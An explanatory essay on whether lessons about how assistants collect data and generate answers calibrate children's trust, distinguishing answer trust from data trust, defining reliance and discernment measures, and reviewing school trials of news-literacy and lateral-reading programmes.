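# Does teaching children how an assistant collects and uses data calibrate their trust in it?

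## What it means for a lesson to calibrate a child's trust

An assistant is a system that answers questions in ordinary language, such as Amazon's voice system Alexa or OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Children use assistants for facts, homework help and sometimes advice. Many of them think an assistant knows more than it does, and many have only a vague idea of what happens to the things they tell it. One proposed remedy is to teach them how the system works. It is hard to tell whether this improves their trust or merely lowers it, because a child can trust an assistant in two separate ways, and can trust too much or too little in each.

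### The path of a spoken question

Suppose a nine-year-old asks the device in the kitchen how many bones a shark has. The microphone was on before she spoke. Usually, a small program on the device compares incoming sound with a wake word, the name that activates the system, and discards whatever does not match. When the program detects a match, sometimes wrongly, the device starts recording and sends the audio to the company's computers. Speech-recognition software there turns the audio into text, and if it mishears a word, every later step uses the wrong text.

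Other software then produces the answer. Older voice systems look the question up in a database or on a web page and read out what they find. Chatbots, and newer voice systems that use the same technology, run on a language model, which is a program that generates a reply piece by piece from statistical patterns in its training text, sometimes with the help of a web search. Either method can fail on this question, which has a false premise. Sharks have cartilage skeletons with no bones. A lookup may return a page about human skeletons, or a language model may generate a plausible number, and the child hears the wrong answer in the same even voice as a right one.

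The exchange is over for the child, but the company may still hold the recording, the transcript, the time and the household's account details. It may later use them to improve its speech recognition, train a new model or choose advertisements, or it may delete them, depending on the company, the settings and national law. A typed question involves no wake word or audio but raises the same issues of storage and later use.

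Mechanism teaching means lessons on how a source works. For an assistant, these lessons could cover four topics: what the company collects from the child, where the answers come from, how the software generates them, and who profits. These topics are easy to confuse, partly because "data" can mean both the recording of a child's voice and the text that went into the language model. But a child has to decide both whether to believe the assistant and what to say to it, and the topics matter to these decisions in different ways. If she learns that a language model can generate fluent falsehoods, she has a very good reason to doubt its claim about sharks, but she still doesn't know who may listen to her recording later. Learning that the company keeps the recording doesn't give her a reason to doubt the claim. Profit matters to both decisions, since a company that sells advertising has a motive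 to keep what she says, and one that sells goods has a motive to make its assistant recommend them.

### Answer trust and data trust

Answer trust is the willingness to believe or act on what an assistant says. Data trust is the willingness to tell it things or let it listen, believing the company will handle the data acceptably.

An assistant can deserve one kind of trust without the other. One that gets 98 out of 100 school questions right, but whose maker keeps every recording for years and passes them to advertisers, deserves high answer trust and low data trust. A chatbot that runs on the school's own computer, deletes each conversation when the lesson ends, and gets a third of its history dates wrong deserves the reverse. If a pupil learned about the recordings and therefore stopped believing the first assistant's arithmetic, that would be a mistake, but it would look like healthy caution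 on a questionnaire that asked only "Do you trust it?"

Children seem able to hold more than one kind of trust in a machine. *Technological and interpersonal trust in child-robot interaction* (2018) analysed the reasons that 87 children aged 7 to 11 gave for trusting, or not trusting, a robot they had just met. Some reasons concerned the robot as technology and others treated it more like a person, but some children cited its technical properties as grounds for interpersonal trust, so one kind can influence the other. This division is related to, but not the same as, the one between trusting an assistant's answers and trusting it with data. Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2023) used a closer scheme in *Learning Affects Trust*, which involved workshops on programming Alexa. They adopted a model that splits trust into competence, predictability, integrity and benevolence, and asked separately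 about the correctness of what Alexa says. Competence and predictability roughly match trust in answers, and integrity and benevolence roughly match trust with data, though the fit is loose because a company without integrity might slant the answers too.

A researcher can misunderstand what a child means by "trustworthy". In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had pupils build chatbots. Pupils aged 10 to 13 made 34 for hobbies or fun, and set up ten of those to give wrong or nonsensical replies. One pupil who had made two chatbots considered both "pretty trustworthy", including the one designed to be wrong, because each did what it was meant to do. A high rating from that pupil would not measure answer trust as defined here.

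Calibrated trust is high where the source deserves it and low where it does not. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished two failures of calibration: misuse, where people rely on a machine inappropriately, and disuse, where they reject what it can do. They also explained that trust guides people when a system is too complex for them to understand fully, as a language model is for a nine-year-old. No lesson will give a child the full picture, so a lesson should be judged by whether a partial one moves her trust in the right direction. That judgment requires a standard for how much trust is appropriate, and many studies lack one. Van Brummelen and colleagues left it to future work to define appropriate levels of trust for different assistants. Without such levels, a rise or fall on a rating scale cannot count as calibration.

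### Measuring the change

One way to judge whether trust is calibrated is to watch decisions instead of asking about attitudes. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who receive advice from AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. They conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because reliance also depends on time pressure and self-confidence. For example, a pupil with five minutes left before class may copy an answer he doubts.

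So a researcher shows a pupil several answers, some right and some wrong, and records which ones the pupil accepts. Four measures follow:

- Over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers
- Discernment = (right answers accepted ÷ all right answers) − (wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers)
- Correct decisions = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers

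In percentage points, discernment equals 100 minus over-reliance minus under-reliance. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance". Studies differ in how they calculate these measures as well as in what they call them. Raees and Papangelis list versions of over- and under-reliance that divide by the number of cases in which the person at first disagreed with the system, so a rate of 50% in one study may not mean the same as 50% in another.

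Suppose an assistant gives a pupil ten answers, eight right and two wrong. Before a lesson, the pupil accepts all ten. Afterwards, the pupil accepts five of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. The table compares this pupil with two others.

| Pupil | Right answers accepted (of 8) | Wrong answers accepted (of 2) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discernment | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
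| Before the lesson | 8 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0 points | 8 |
| After the lesson | 5 | 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 points | 6 |
| A general sceptic | 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 5 |
| A pupil who catches one error | 8 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 points | 9 |

The lesson raised discernment from 0 to 12.5 points but cut the number of correct decisions from eight to six. The two measures can move in opposite directions because discernment gives right and wrong answers equal weight as groups, however many there are of each, while the number of correct decisions counts every answer once. This assistant is right four times as often as it is wrong, so doubting its right answers can lose more correct decisions than doubting its wrong answers gains.

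The last three pupils all have the same over-reliance, 50%. An experimenter who tested only wrong answers would therefore report the same success for the general sceptic, who now believes both true and false answers less, as for the pupil who learned to catch an error without losing any belief in true answers. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) made this objection to studies that show people only false news. It recommends discernment as the main outcome, followed by separate results for true and false items, since very different changes in belief can produce the same change in discernment. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that past work on AI advice often examined over-reliance and under-reliance separately. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 experiments reported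 over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance.

The assistant's error rate belongs in the report as well. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, *O* is over-reliance and *U* is under-reliance, then

correct decisions = *p* × (1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *O*).

When the assistant is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), the pupil's score after the lesson is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the assistant is right only half the time, the same pupil, with the same habits of doubt, scores about 0.56, which is better than the 0.5 that comes from accepting everything. The lesson helps only when the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time, because above that point the pupil would score higher by accepting everything.

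Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the general limits for yes-or-no decisions. If a system is right seven times in ten, a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations may end up anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven. How much people accept is therefore a poor measure of how well they choose, but it does limit how well they can do. When a system is right 90% of the time, anyone who accepts fewer than 80% of its recommendations must do worse than the system alone, even with perfect judgement about which to keep. The same limit applies to the pupil in the example, who accepts only six of the ten answers and so can reach eight correct decisions at best, the same as by accepting them all. As assistants become more accurate, people can reject fewer answers before they do worse than the assistant alone.

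These measures have gaps. Rejecting a false claim about shark bones counts as a correct decision, even if the girl still doesn't know the true answer. A pupil may also accept a right answer because she already knew it, which doesn't measure how well she judges the assistant. To catch this, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used designs in which people typically decide once before the advice and again after it. Every column of the table also treats an error about sharks and an error about the dose of a medicine as equally serious, unless the researcher assigns weights. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state such choices before the experiment begins.

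If a test includes only two wrong answers, a single lucky guess changes measured over-reliance by 50 points, so a careful experimenter will include many more. The test then has a far higher proportion of errors than the pupil would meet at home, which exaggerates the benefit of any lesson that teaches doubt. If a study reports separate rates for right and wrong answers, readers can recalculate the result with a realistic value of *p*.

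It is harder to score a child's trust in an assistant with her data than her trust in its factual answers, which can be checked. A researcher could list things a child might tell an assistant, such as the topic of her homework, her address or a friend's secret, and subtract her willingness to share the risky items from her willingness to share the harmless ones. But someone must first decide which items are risky, and that depends on what the company does with the information and what the family minds her sharing.

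### The analogy with media literacy

Much of the hope for mechanism teaching about assistants comes by analogy from media literacy, the teaching of how to find and judge news and other media. Schools have taught pupils how news organisations produce their stories, and researchers have tested the results. To get from there to assistants, an argument needs three claims, and each could be false while the others hold:

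1. Lessons change what pupils know about how a source works.
2. That knowledge changes how well they judge what the source tells them.
3. What happens with news also happens with assistants.

The claim about knowledge is the easiest to test but the least informative, since a pupil can recite where a chatbot's answers come from and still go on copying them. A lesson may also make pupils more sceptical in general without improving their judgement. *Rhyme or reason* (2025) reports emerging evidence that traditional media-literacy interventions seem to make people more sceptical of true information as well as false. That side effect would be harmful if the assistant is usually right, for the reason given in the table.

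Applying news lessons to assistants raises different doubts. A news story usually has a publisher and a page, and a pupil can practise lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to see what other sources say about it. A spoken reply may come with no source to look up, and a chatbot may give two pupils different replies to the same question. Ragone and colleagues (2026) write that children often cannot tell a system that appears intelligent from one that is reliable. A lesson on how reporters and editors work also teaches little about what a company does with a child's voice, so even if everything pupils gained from news lessons carried over, it would mostly concern answer trust.

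Different kinds of study test different parts of this argument. A survey can show what children believe about assistants and whether those who know more also trust less, but not whether the knowledge caused the difference. A laboratory experiment can test causes. For example, it can measure how an error affects children's beliefs by having a machine err in front of one group and not another, though usually within one sitting and with a machine that follows a script. Workshops are closer to teaching, but most only compare the same children before and after. Without a comparison group, a change may come from the novelty of the day or from answering the same questions twice.

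When classroom trials randomly assign pupils or classes to the lesson or to ordinary teaching, researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the lesson. School trials on news do this only for the first two claims. Testing the third requires showing pupils both right and wrong answers from an assistant, and testing data trust requires asking or observing what pupils are willing to tell the assistant.

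## School trials that teach how news is made

Many American teenagers think newsrooms are dishonest. The News Literacy Project's *“Biased,” “Boring” and “Bad”* (2025) reports a survey of 756 people aged 13 to 18, which the research company SSRS conducted in spring 2025 with a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points. Half said that professional journalists and their organisations make up details such as quotes often or almost always, and 60% said the same about taking photos and videos out of context. Only 30% thought that they confirm facts that often, and only 23% thought that they correct their errors that often. Only 32% of the teenagers could think of a film or television programme about journalism, and those who could were likely to name Spider-Man.

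The News Literacy Project is a non-profit that provides lessons on news and wants American schools to require them. In its press release, *New study suggests misperceptions drive distrust of news media* (2025), Kim Bowman, a co-author of the survey, suggests that teenagers may distrust the press because nobody has taught them how credible newsrooms work. If so, lessons on how news is made should raise trust.

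### Why learning about newsrooms might raise trust

A pupil who believes that reporters routinely invent quotes has little reason to trust a newspaper more than a stranger's post. If she learns that some newsrooms require a second source for serious claims and publish corrections, she has a reason to believe those newsrooms and knows what to look for in others. Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project made a related point to Klein (2025), in *84% of Teens Distrust the News. Why That Matters for Schools*. He argued that teenagers who regard everything they see online about current events as "news" from "the media" will blame news organisations for the tricks of influencers and partisan sites.

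Klein also interviewed a 16-year-old in West Virginia who had expected heavy bias from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. After he started a journalism class and began to distinguish the channels' reporters from their commentators, he judged the reporters' bias to be "slight". His account shows how teaching pupils how news is made could work, but he is one pupil, and nobody tested whether his judgements of particular stories had improved.

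Pupils can come to trust the news more without getting better at telling true stories from false ones. Suppose a pupil believes five out of ten true stories and three out of ten false ones. Her discernment, the gap between those two rates, is 20 percentage points. If a lesson helps her recognise careful reporting, she may believe seven true stories and still three false ones, which doubles her discernment to 40 points. If the lesson merely persuades her that the media in general are honest, she may believe seven true stories and five false ones, which leaves her discernment at 20. Judged by a question about trust in the news, she would appear to improve in both cases. An honest lesson could also lower trust by teaching pupils that editors choose which stories to run and that many news organisations need advertisers.

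Survey evidence linking lessons to trust is correlational. In the News Literacy Project's *News Literacy in America* (2024), 39% of teenagers said that at least one class that year had included media-literacy instruction, 35% said none had, and 26% were unsure. The organisation found, Klein reports, that teenagers who trusted the news more were more likely to remember such lessons. The lessons may have raised their trust, but schools that offer media literacy may also differ from other schools in other ways, and pupils who already like the news may be more likely to remember a lesson about it.

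The same problem affects the claim that misperceptions cause distrust, because the survey measured beliefs about newsrooms and attitudes to them at the same time. A teenager who already dislikes the media may choose the worst answer about invented quotes without having any particular belief about how reporters work. The answers are also hard to mark as right or wrong, since "professional journalists" could mean the staff of a careful newspaper or of a gossip site.

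Even if lessons on how news is made do raise trust in news, similar lessons about assistants may need to lower trust in them to be accurate. Many teenagers seem to start with too little trust in careful newsrooms, while many children start with too much faith in what an assistant knows. Better judgement, rather than higher trust, could carry over from news to assistants, and researchers have to test pupils on particular stories to measure it.

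### Fifteen lessons in UK primary schools

The Guardian Foundation created NewsWise, a news-literacy programme for children aged 9 to 11, with the National Literacy Trust and the PSHE Association. Its 15 one-hour lessons form a "Journalist Training School". The first four cover what news is for and how journalists produce it. In the next five, pupils learn to separate fact from opinion, recognise biased language and spot false stories. In the last six, they plan, write, edit and publish their own news report. Teachers usually needed three to five weeks to teach the programme, and most classes also questioned a working journalist.

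*Developing both news literacy and civic engagement in young children* (Polizzi, Harrison and McLoughlin, 2024) describes a randomised trial of NewsWise with 1,972 pupils in 40 schools across the four nations of the UK. Twenty schools taught the programme and 20 kept to their ordinary curriculum. In this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, chance assigns whole schools instead of individual pupils, so children in the comparison group don't pick up the lessons from classmates. However, pupils in one school tend to resemble each other, so 1,972 pupils in 40 schools provide less information than the same number chosen separately.

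The main evidence comes from a test in which pupils judged 12 online news items as "real", "fake" or "not enough information to decide". Polizzi and colleagues explain that the real items were stories from reputable sources. The researchers made the fake ones by altering real stories, for example by adding misspellings, a wrong web address or a picture unrelated to the headline. They made the undecidable ones by removing details such as the author's name. Pupils took the test before the lessons, straight after them and three months later.

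| Average score | Before | After the lessons | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsWise schools | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| Comparison schools | 42% | 42% | 44% |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant both times, but small. Random guessing would average four right answers out of 12, and these pupils began with about five. NewsWise added roughly 0.4 of an answer. The evaluators reported standardised effect sizes of 0.36 after the lessons and 0.40 at follow-up, and called them moderate. The usual calculation, dividing the extra gain by the standard deviation of pupils' scores (about 0.15 of full marks), gives roughly 0.2, which researchers normally call small.

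In an earlier evaluation, the share of pupils who could correctly judge two out of three stories rose from 49% before NewsWise to 68% after it. Some of that rise might have happened without the lessons, which is why the comparison schools in the randomised trial mattered. Those schools improved by two points between the first test and the last, although the two studies used different tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

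The trial is less informative about calibration. The evaluators averaged all 12 items into one score, so the result does not show whether pupils became better at recognising real stories, fake ones or undecidable ones. A child who answered "fake" more often would score higher on the fake stories but lower on the other two groups, so the score penalises blanket suspicion to some extent. However, readers cannot calculate discernment without separate results for each group.

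The clues in the test also matched the lessons closely. In focus groups, pupils who had taken NewsWise listed spelling mistakes, strange links and mismatched pictures as signs of a false story, and the researchers had put these same faults in several of the fake items. Children can use such clues without knowing anything about how reporters work. They would also be little help with an assistant, which can give a false answer with perfect spelling and no picture.

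Missing data weaken the result further. Of the pupils who took the first survey, the evaluators could match only about 60% to a survey taken straight after the lessons and about half to a follow-up survey. One comparison school with 106 pupils dropped out, and some teachers told children to leave their names off the forms. Pupils' first answers barely predicted whose later answers would be missing, but the two groups could still have lost different kinds of pupils. Only seven of the 20 NewsWise schools sent in reports confirming that they had finished the whole programme, and results varied considerably between schools. If many classes skipped lessons, the complete programme may work better than it appeared to in the trial.

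*News Literacy Education and Civic Engagement among Primary School Children* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about spotting misinformation, but it draws on the same trial, so it is not a second test of the programme.

### Confidence rises more easily than checking

The other outcomes in the NewsWise trial were self-reported. The evaluators found no significant overall effect on pupils' interest in the news, their attitudes to it, their knowledge of how it works, or how they judged and checked stories. Civic engagement, which covered awareness of social issues and activities such as volunteering, did not improve either. When the evaluators asked NewsWise pupils three months after the lessons whether they did things such as checking stories more or less than before, "less" was generally a more common answer than "more".

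The focus groups were more positive. Many pupils said they had a new interest in the news, and one said they had not checked stories before because they had not thought there was much fake news. But teachers had helped choose the pupils and stayed in the room during the discussions, so the pupils may have been unusually keen or just being polite.

Answers to individual survey questions hint that NewsWise pupils became more confident than the comparison group that they could spot fake news and name trustworthy places to find news. Both differences appeared straight after the lessons and were still there three months later. NewsWise pupils also reported checking facts more at first, but that difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The evaluators treat these results as tentative, partly because most of the statistical models for single questions did not converge, which means that the software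 could not produce a reliable estimate.

A Dutch trial found a similar split between confidence and checking. In *Testing an intervention to stimulate early adolescents’ news literacy application*, Tamboer, Molenaar and colleagues (2023) tested an online programme called Bubble with 258 pupils, nearly all aged 12 to 15. Over three lessons, the pupils watched videos about how news is produced and took a quiz on them. Then, in pairs, they decided whether to inform, entertain, persuade or mislead, chose an outlet and an audience, and wrote an article from a sheet of facts. Finally, they read other pairs' articles and tried to work out what those pairs had chosen.

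Afterwards, pupils who had used Bubble were more confident that they could do things such as find trustworthy news. They averaged 4.64 on a six-point scale, against 4.27 for pupils still waiting to take the lessons, after adjustment for earlier scores, age, gender and type of education. The groups did not differ significantly in news analysis (how often pupils reflected on matters such as trustworthiness) or news evaluation (how often they did things such as looking for the same news elsewhere). There was also no significant change in motivation, news consumption, the value pupils placed on media literacy or what they thought their classmates and teachers expected.

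Confidence without better judgement could do harm, because a pupil who feels able to spot false stories may stop checking them. The Bubble trial cannot show whether this happened, since all its outcomes were self-reported. Tamboer and colleagues say future studies should test whether greater confidence reflects greater skill. Pupils also filled in the second questionnaire during the last lesson, so they had little chance to change what they did in a typical week. Because of a technical fault, they had received no scores for the articles they wrote and checked.

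### How little four schools can establish

The Bubble trial found no significant effect on news evaluation or news analysis, but the lessons may still have had an effect. The estimated difference in news evaluation was zero, with a margin of error from about −0.4 to +0.4 points on the six-point scale. For news analysis, the margin of error ran from about −0.1 to +0.6. Both ranges include a gain as large as the 0.38-point gain in confidence.

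The trial's positive result is also uncertain, because only four schools took part. Two were randomly assigned to take the lessons first and two to wait. There are only six ways to choose two schools out of four, so even if the lessons had no effect, the two schools that took them first would be the two highest-scoring about 17% of the time. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, and a comparison of four school averages can never meet that standard. With 40 schools split evenly, as in NewsWise, there are more than 137 billion possible assignments.

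Random assignment reliably makes groups similar only when there are many units to assign. Here, the pupils who took the lessons averaged 14.5 years old, and those who waited averaged 12.8. The groups also differed in their type of secondary education. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but when two groups' ages barely overlap, there are few pupils of the same age to compare directly, so the adjustment depends heavily on assumptions about how scores change with age.

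The researchers also allowed for similarities between pupils in the same class, but four schools were too few to allow for similarities within schools. In one analysis, about 9% of the variation in news analysis lay between classes. If each class had 20 pupils, the standard correction would divide the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.09, or 2.71. The 258 pupils would then provide about as much information as 95 unrelated pupils, fewer than the 245 the researchers had calculated they needed.

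### Showing pupils what to do

How teachers present the material may matter as much as what it covers. In *Don’t tell me how to fact-check; show me, and let me try!*, Nygren and Axelsson (2026) studied 859 Swedish sixth-graders who took part in Free Speech Day, a media-literacy programme from Sweden's public-service media. Some pupils heard a professional fact-checker explain how to check information online, some saw animations of the process, and others watched videos that demonstrated it on authentic material. The demonstrations worked better than the explanations or the animations. Feedback and practice also mattered, which is consistent with what Tamboer and colleagues suspected, that the lack of feedback made Bubble less effective.

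This study provides evidence about how to teach fact-checking, but it does not show whether pupils need to know how a newsroom works. It does give reason for caution about inviting an expert to describe one. The study had mixed effects on pupils' attitudes to credible news sources, and Nygren and Axelsson conclude that lessons need to support trust in good sources as well as fact-checking.

Teaching students how false news is made does not have to reduce their trust in good sources. In the online game Bad News, players learn how manipulation works by acting as someone who spreads false news. For *Bad News in the civics classroom*, Axelsson, Nygren and colleagues had 516 Swedish upper-secondary students play it alone, in pairs or as a whole class. Afterwards, the students were better at recognising manipulation techniques in social media posts and had more positive attitudes to credible news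 sources.

However, recognising a technique is a narrower skill than judging a news story, and short lessons may not have lasting effects. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a study of 459 upper-secondary students that compared three kinds of short teaching, including Bad News. None had a long-term effect on students' ability to tell credible from misleading news. NewsWise pupils kept their small advantage for three months, but they were younger, had many more lessons and took a different test.

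### Separating production from the rest

Neither NewsWise nor Bubble can show whether learning how news is produced improves judgement, because both combined it with other activities. NewsWise pupils also practised spotting false stories, and Bubble pupils also checked each other's articles. The comparison groups received none of this, so any difference between the groups can be attributed only to each programme as a whole.

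To separate the effects of the lessons' parts, researchers would need four groups: one that learns how news is made, one that learns to check stories, one that learns both and one that learns neither. The table uses the NewsWise scores from straight after the lessons to show why two groups are not enough. Only the first and last rows contain observed results, and the middle rows are hypothetical.

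| Lessons received | If only production lessons help | If only checking lessons help | If pupils need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Production only | 45% | 42% | 42% |
| Checking only | 42% | 45% | 42% |
| Both | 45% | 45% | 45% |

All three explanations fit the results equally well, but a school would choose different lessons depending on which is right. If the second is right, the school could drop the material on how news is made without lowering students' scores on this test.

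Such a trial would be expensive. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many schools, because the number needed rises with the square of the precision required. If production lessons accounted for half of the NewsWise gain, a trial as sensitive as the original would need roughly 160 schools just to compare those lessons with ordinary teaching. Ideally, the comparison pupils would spend the same number of hours on another special project, so that the effects of novelty and extra attention are not mistaken for effects of learning about news.

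An easier approach is to measure what pupils know about news production and see whether those who learn more also judge stories better. This would still be a correlation, since able or interested pupils may improve at both, but it could at least show whether the proposed explanation is plausible. NewsWise offers only a weak version of this check, because its questions about how news works did not consistently measure one thing. Their reliability score was 0.54, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The answers tentatively suggest a small early gain in understanding, for example that two people can take different information from the same story. Three months later that gain had disappeared, but the advantage on the news test remained. If the questions measured the relevant knowledge, something other than that knowledge probably kept the test scores up.

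Tamboer and colleagues focused on skills, motivation and social norms partly because earlier research had found no clear relation between young adolescents' knowledge and how often they analysed or checked the news. They did not measure knowledge as an outcome of the Bubble trial, so the trial cannot show whether the videos taught pupils how news is produced or whether learning this helped them.

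Writing an article makes the parts even harder to separate, because it teaches pupils about production and also gives them practice in choosing facts, naming sources and noticing what a story leaves out. In Bubble, some pairs could write a deliberately misleading story, which is closer to what players do in Bad News than to a lesson on how a careful newsroom works. A trial that tested only production knowledge would have to leave out the writing, although pupils in the NewsWise focus groups and teachers in separate interviews named producing a news report among the parts they enjoyed most.

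## School trials that teach pupils to check sources

Some courses teach pupils to check who is making a claim they come across and whether anyone reliable agrees with it. These courses spend little time on newsrooms.

### Four sessions in Bihar

Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, tested a course of this kind in Bihar, India's poorest state, with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. The researchers randomly chose which villages received it. Over 14 weeks, pupils in those villages attended four 90-minute sessions in community libraries after school, with homework in between. Pupils in the other villages had four sessions of conversational English, so both groups had new teachers, group exercises and the promise of a government certificate. Families signed up before the villages were assigned, without knowing which subject they would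 get, so neither course could attract keener pupils.

The first session covered what misinformation is and the harm it does. The second covered bias in people's own thinking and in the news media. In the third, pupils learned to judge sources, verify claims and decide what to pass on, using tools such as reverse image search and WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. The last covered vaccines and how to disagree with relatives, and pupils acted out a family dinner at which a parent repeats a false health claim. Teachers taught pupils to be wary of emotional language and to match the source to the subject, for example by asking a government health worker about an illness. They did not recommend particular newspapers or channels.

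In the weeks after the last session, interviewers asked pupils to rate eight health claims, four true (such as "smoking causes lung cancer") and four false (such as "cow urine cures COVID-19"). Only two of the eight had come up in class. About four months after the course, interviewers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils and also asked them to rate political stories that had spread during India's 2024 election, a subject the course had avoided. The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary.

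| Outcome | Soon after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health claims from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true political claims from false ones | – | 0.31 |
| Judging which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Deciding which stories to share | 0.21 | – |
| Preferring evidence-based health care | 0.21 | – |
| Taking action against misinformation | no significant effect | – |
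| Awareness of misinformation and bias | no significant effect | – |

Amar and colleagues estimate that the programme moved the median pupil from the 50th to the 61st percentile of the comparison group. Their figures include every pupil in the chosen villages, although only about half attended all four sessions. The effect was larger for those who did. Parents of pupils who took the course also became better at telling true health claims from false ones, by 0.27 standard deviations, perhaps because pupils brought handouts and homework home.

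The political result gives reason to hope that lessons about news will help pupils with assistants, because pupils applied what they had learned to a subject they had not been taught. However, they were still judging the same sort of claim, and they did not receive it through a new technology.

The course changed pupils' actions less than their judgements. The researchers offered pupils a lottery in which they could choose a subscription to a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine as the prize. They also invited pupils to become "truth ambassadors", who would help local government dispel false rumours in a crisis. Overall, the course made pupils no more likely to choose the newspaper or to volunteer. Boys became more willing to act but girls did not, which Amar and colleagues attribute to norms that discourage girls from confrontation and public roles.

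One session explained how news media become biased, yet pupils who took the course did no better on questions testing awareness of media and cognitive bias than pupils who had studied English. They judged claims better but were no better at defining the concepts behind the lesson. This may be partly because the questions were abstract and came at least two months after the session. But the NewsWise results are similar, and knowledge of how the source works does not seem to explain the better judgement in either trial.

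The researchers acknowledge that some of the effect may come from differences between the teachers, because they had to recruit the English teachers separately. The course also combined so many elements that the trial cannot show which worked. The course may have stood out in a state where only half the enrolled children were present when surveyors visited public schools. Amar and colleagues put the cost at $4.84 per pupil, or under $1 if existing teachers took the classes, but those teachers might not get the same results.

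### Leaving the page

Only 19% of the Bihar pupils used the internet. Pupils with a browser can check a source themselves by lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) drew this technique from the habits of professional fact-checkers.

*Students Are Easily Duped Online. We Can Teach Them Better* (Wineburg, 2023) gives an example of how students judge websites without such teaching. When a teacher in Wisconsin asked his students to compare two websites about nutrition, nearly two-thirds preferred the site of the International Life Science Institute, a group funded by corporate members that has cast doubt on advice to eat less sugar. The students liked its dot-org address, its scientific reports and its international reach. They could not have learned from the site that Mars, which makes M&M's, had left the group because it did not want to be involved in "advocacy-led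 studies". Wineburg concludes that the students needed to think less about the page, because the organisation controlled everything on it, and to look sooner at what others said.

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested six one-hour lessons on lateral reading. Over three months, teachers in an urban school district taught them to 271 students, whom the researchers compared with 228 students in ordinary classes. Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025) identifies the classes as 12th-grade government courses in Lincoln, Nebraska, so most of the students would have been 17 or 18. Because of an earlier pilot with 441 students, the researchers chose to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and they gave most of the extra time to lateral reading.

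In one lesson, the teacher begins by judging two sources on appearance alone. The Against Malaria Foundation's website has a dot-com address, a plain design and prominent requests for money. A doctor's social media post links to an article and comes from an account with more than 280,000 followers. Students then search for information about each source and find that the charity is well respected, while the doctor sells disputed supplements and has received several warnings from American regulators about illegal medical claims. The same technique raises their trust in the charity and lowers their trust in the doctor, as calibration requires.

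According to Wineburg, the lessons nearly doubled students' ability to make wise choices compared with students in regular classes. Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that students became twice as likely to spot questionable websites as before. But even doubled scores may be low, because American students tend to start low. When Wineburg's team gave 3,446 high school students an internet connection and a video that supposedly showed ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries, only three traced it to its real origin in Russia.

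In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues report an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, which also sounds more modest than a doubling. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who took the lessons would outscore a randomly chosen comparison student about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the lessons had no effect.

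Four of the test's six tasks presented only a doubtful source: an article whose author had a conflict of interest, an anonymous photo, a climate website funded by fossil-fuel companies, and an unattributed post by an unknown user. A student who distrusted everything would judge all four correctly, though she might not be able to explain why. The other two tasks paired a better source with a worse one, such as a well-referenced Wikipedia entry with an individual's page on a university website, so distrusting everything would not help. A total score therefore rewards justified doubt more than justified trust.

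Younger pupils can learn lateral reading too. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied 2,278 middle and high school students who took a course called CTRL-F, and found that they preferred and used lateral reading more after the course. But only 316 of those students were in classes with a matched comparison group.

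Lateral reading can involve checking whether a source is knowledgeable and honest, or whether anyone independent confirms its claim. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), which examines how students reason during lateral reading lessons, covers both. A 2026 trial with 2,666 German adults, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, taught one group to look up news outlets and another to search for the claim itself. Both groups became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though chance could explain some of the gains. Looking up outlets mainly reduced trust in bad sources, while searching for claims increased trust in good ones. Two weeks later all the groups had improved, including the one that had received no training, and the differences between them were no longer statistically detectable.

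### How much teaching it takes

Martini and colleagues randomly assigned 100 Italian school classes to a comparison group or to watch one of three videos, each about 19 minutes long. One video demonstrated lateral reading on a report about polar bears, one explained common mental biases, and one used inoculation, which means showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. The 2,288 pupils, whose average age was 16, then judged the scientific validity of three Instagram posts on their phones.

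None of the videos improved pupils' accuracy. Pupils who reported reading laterally did better, and the video on lateral reading made the practice more common, but too few pupils took it up to change the average. Pupils who read laterally may also have been more careful to begin with. Across all the classes, about 23% of pupils failed at least one of three attention-check questions.

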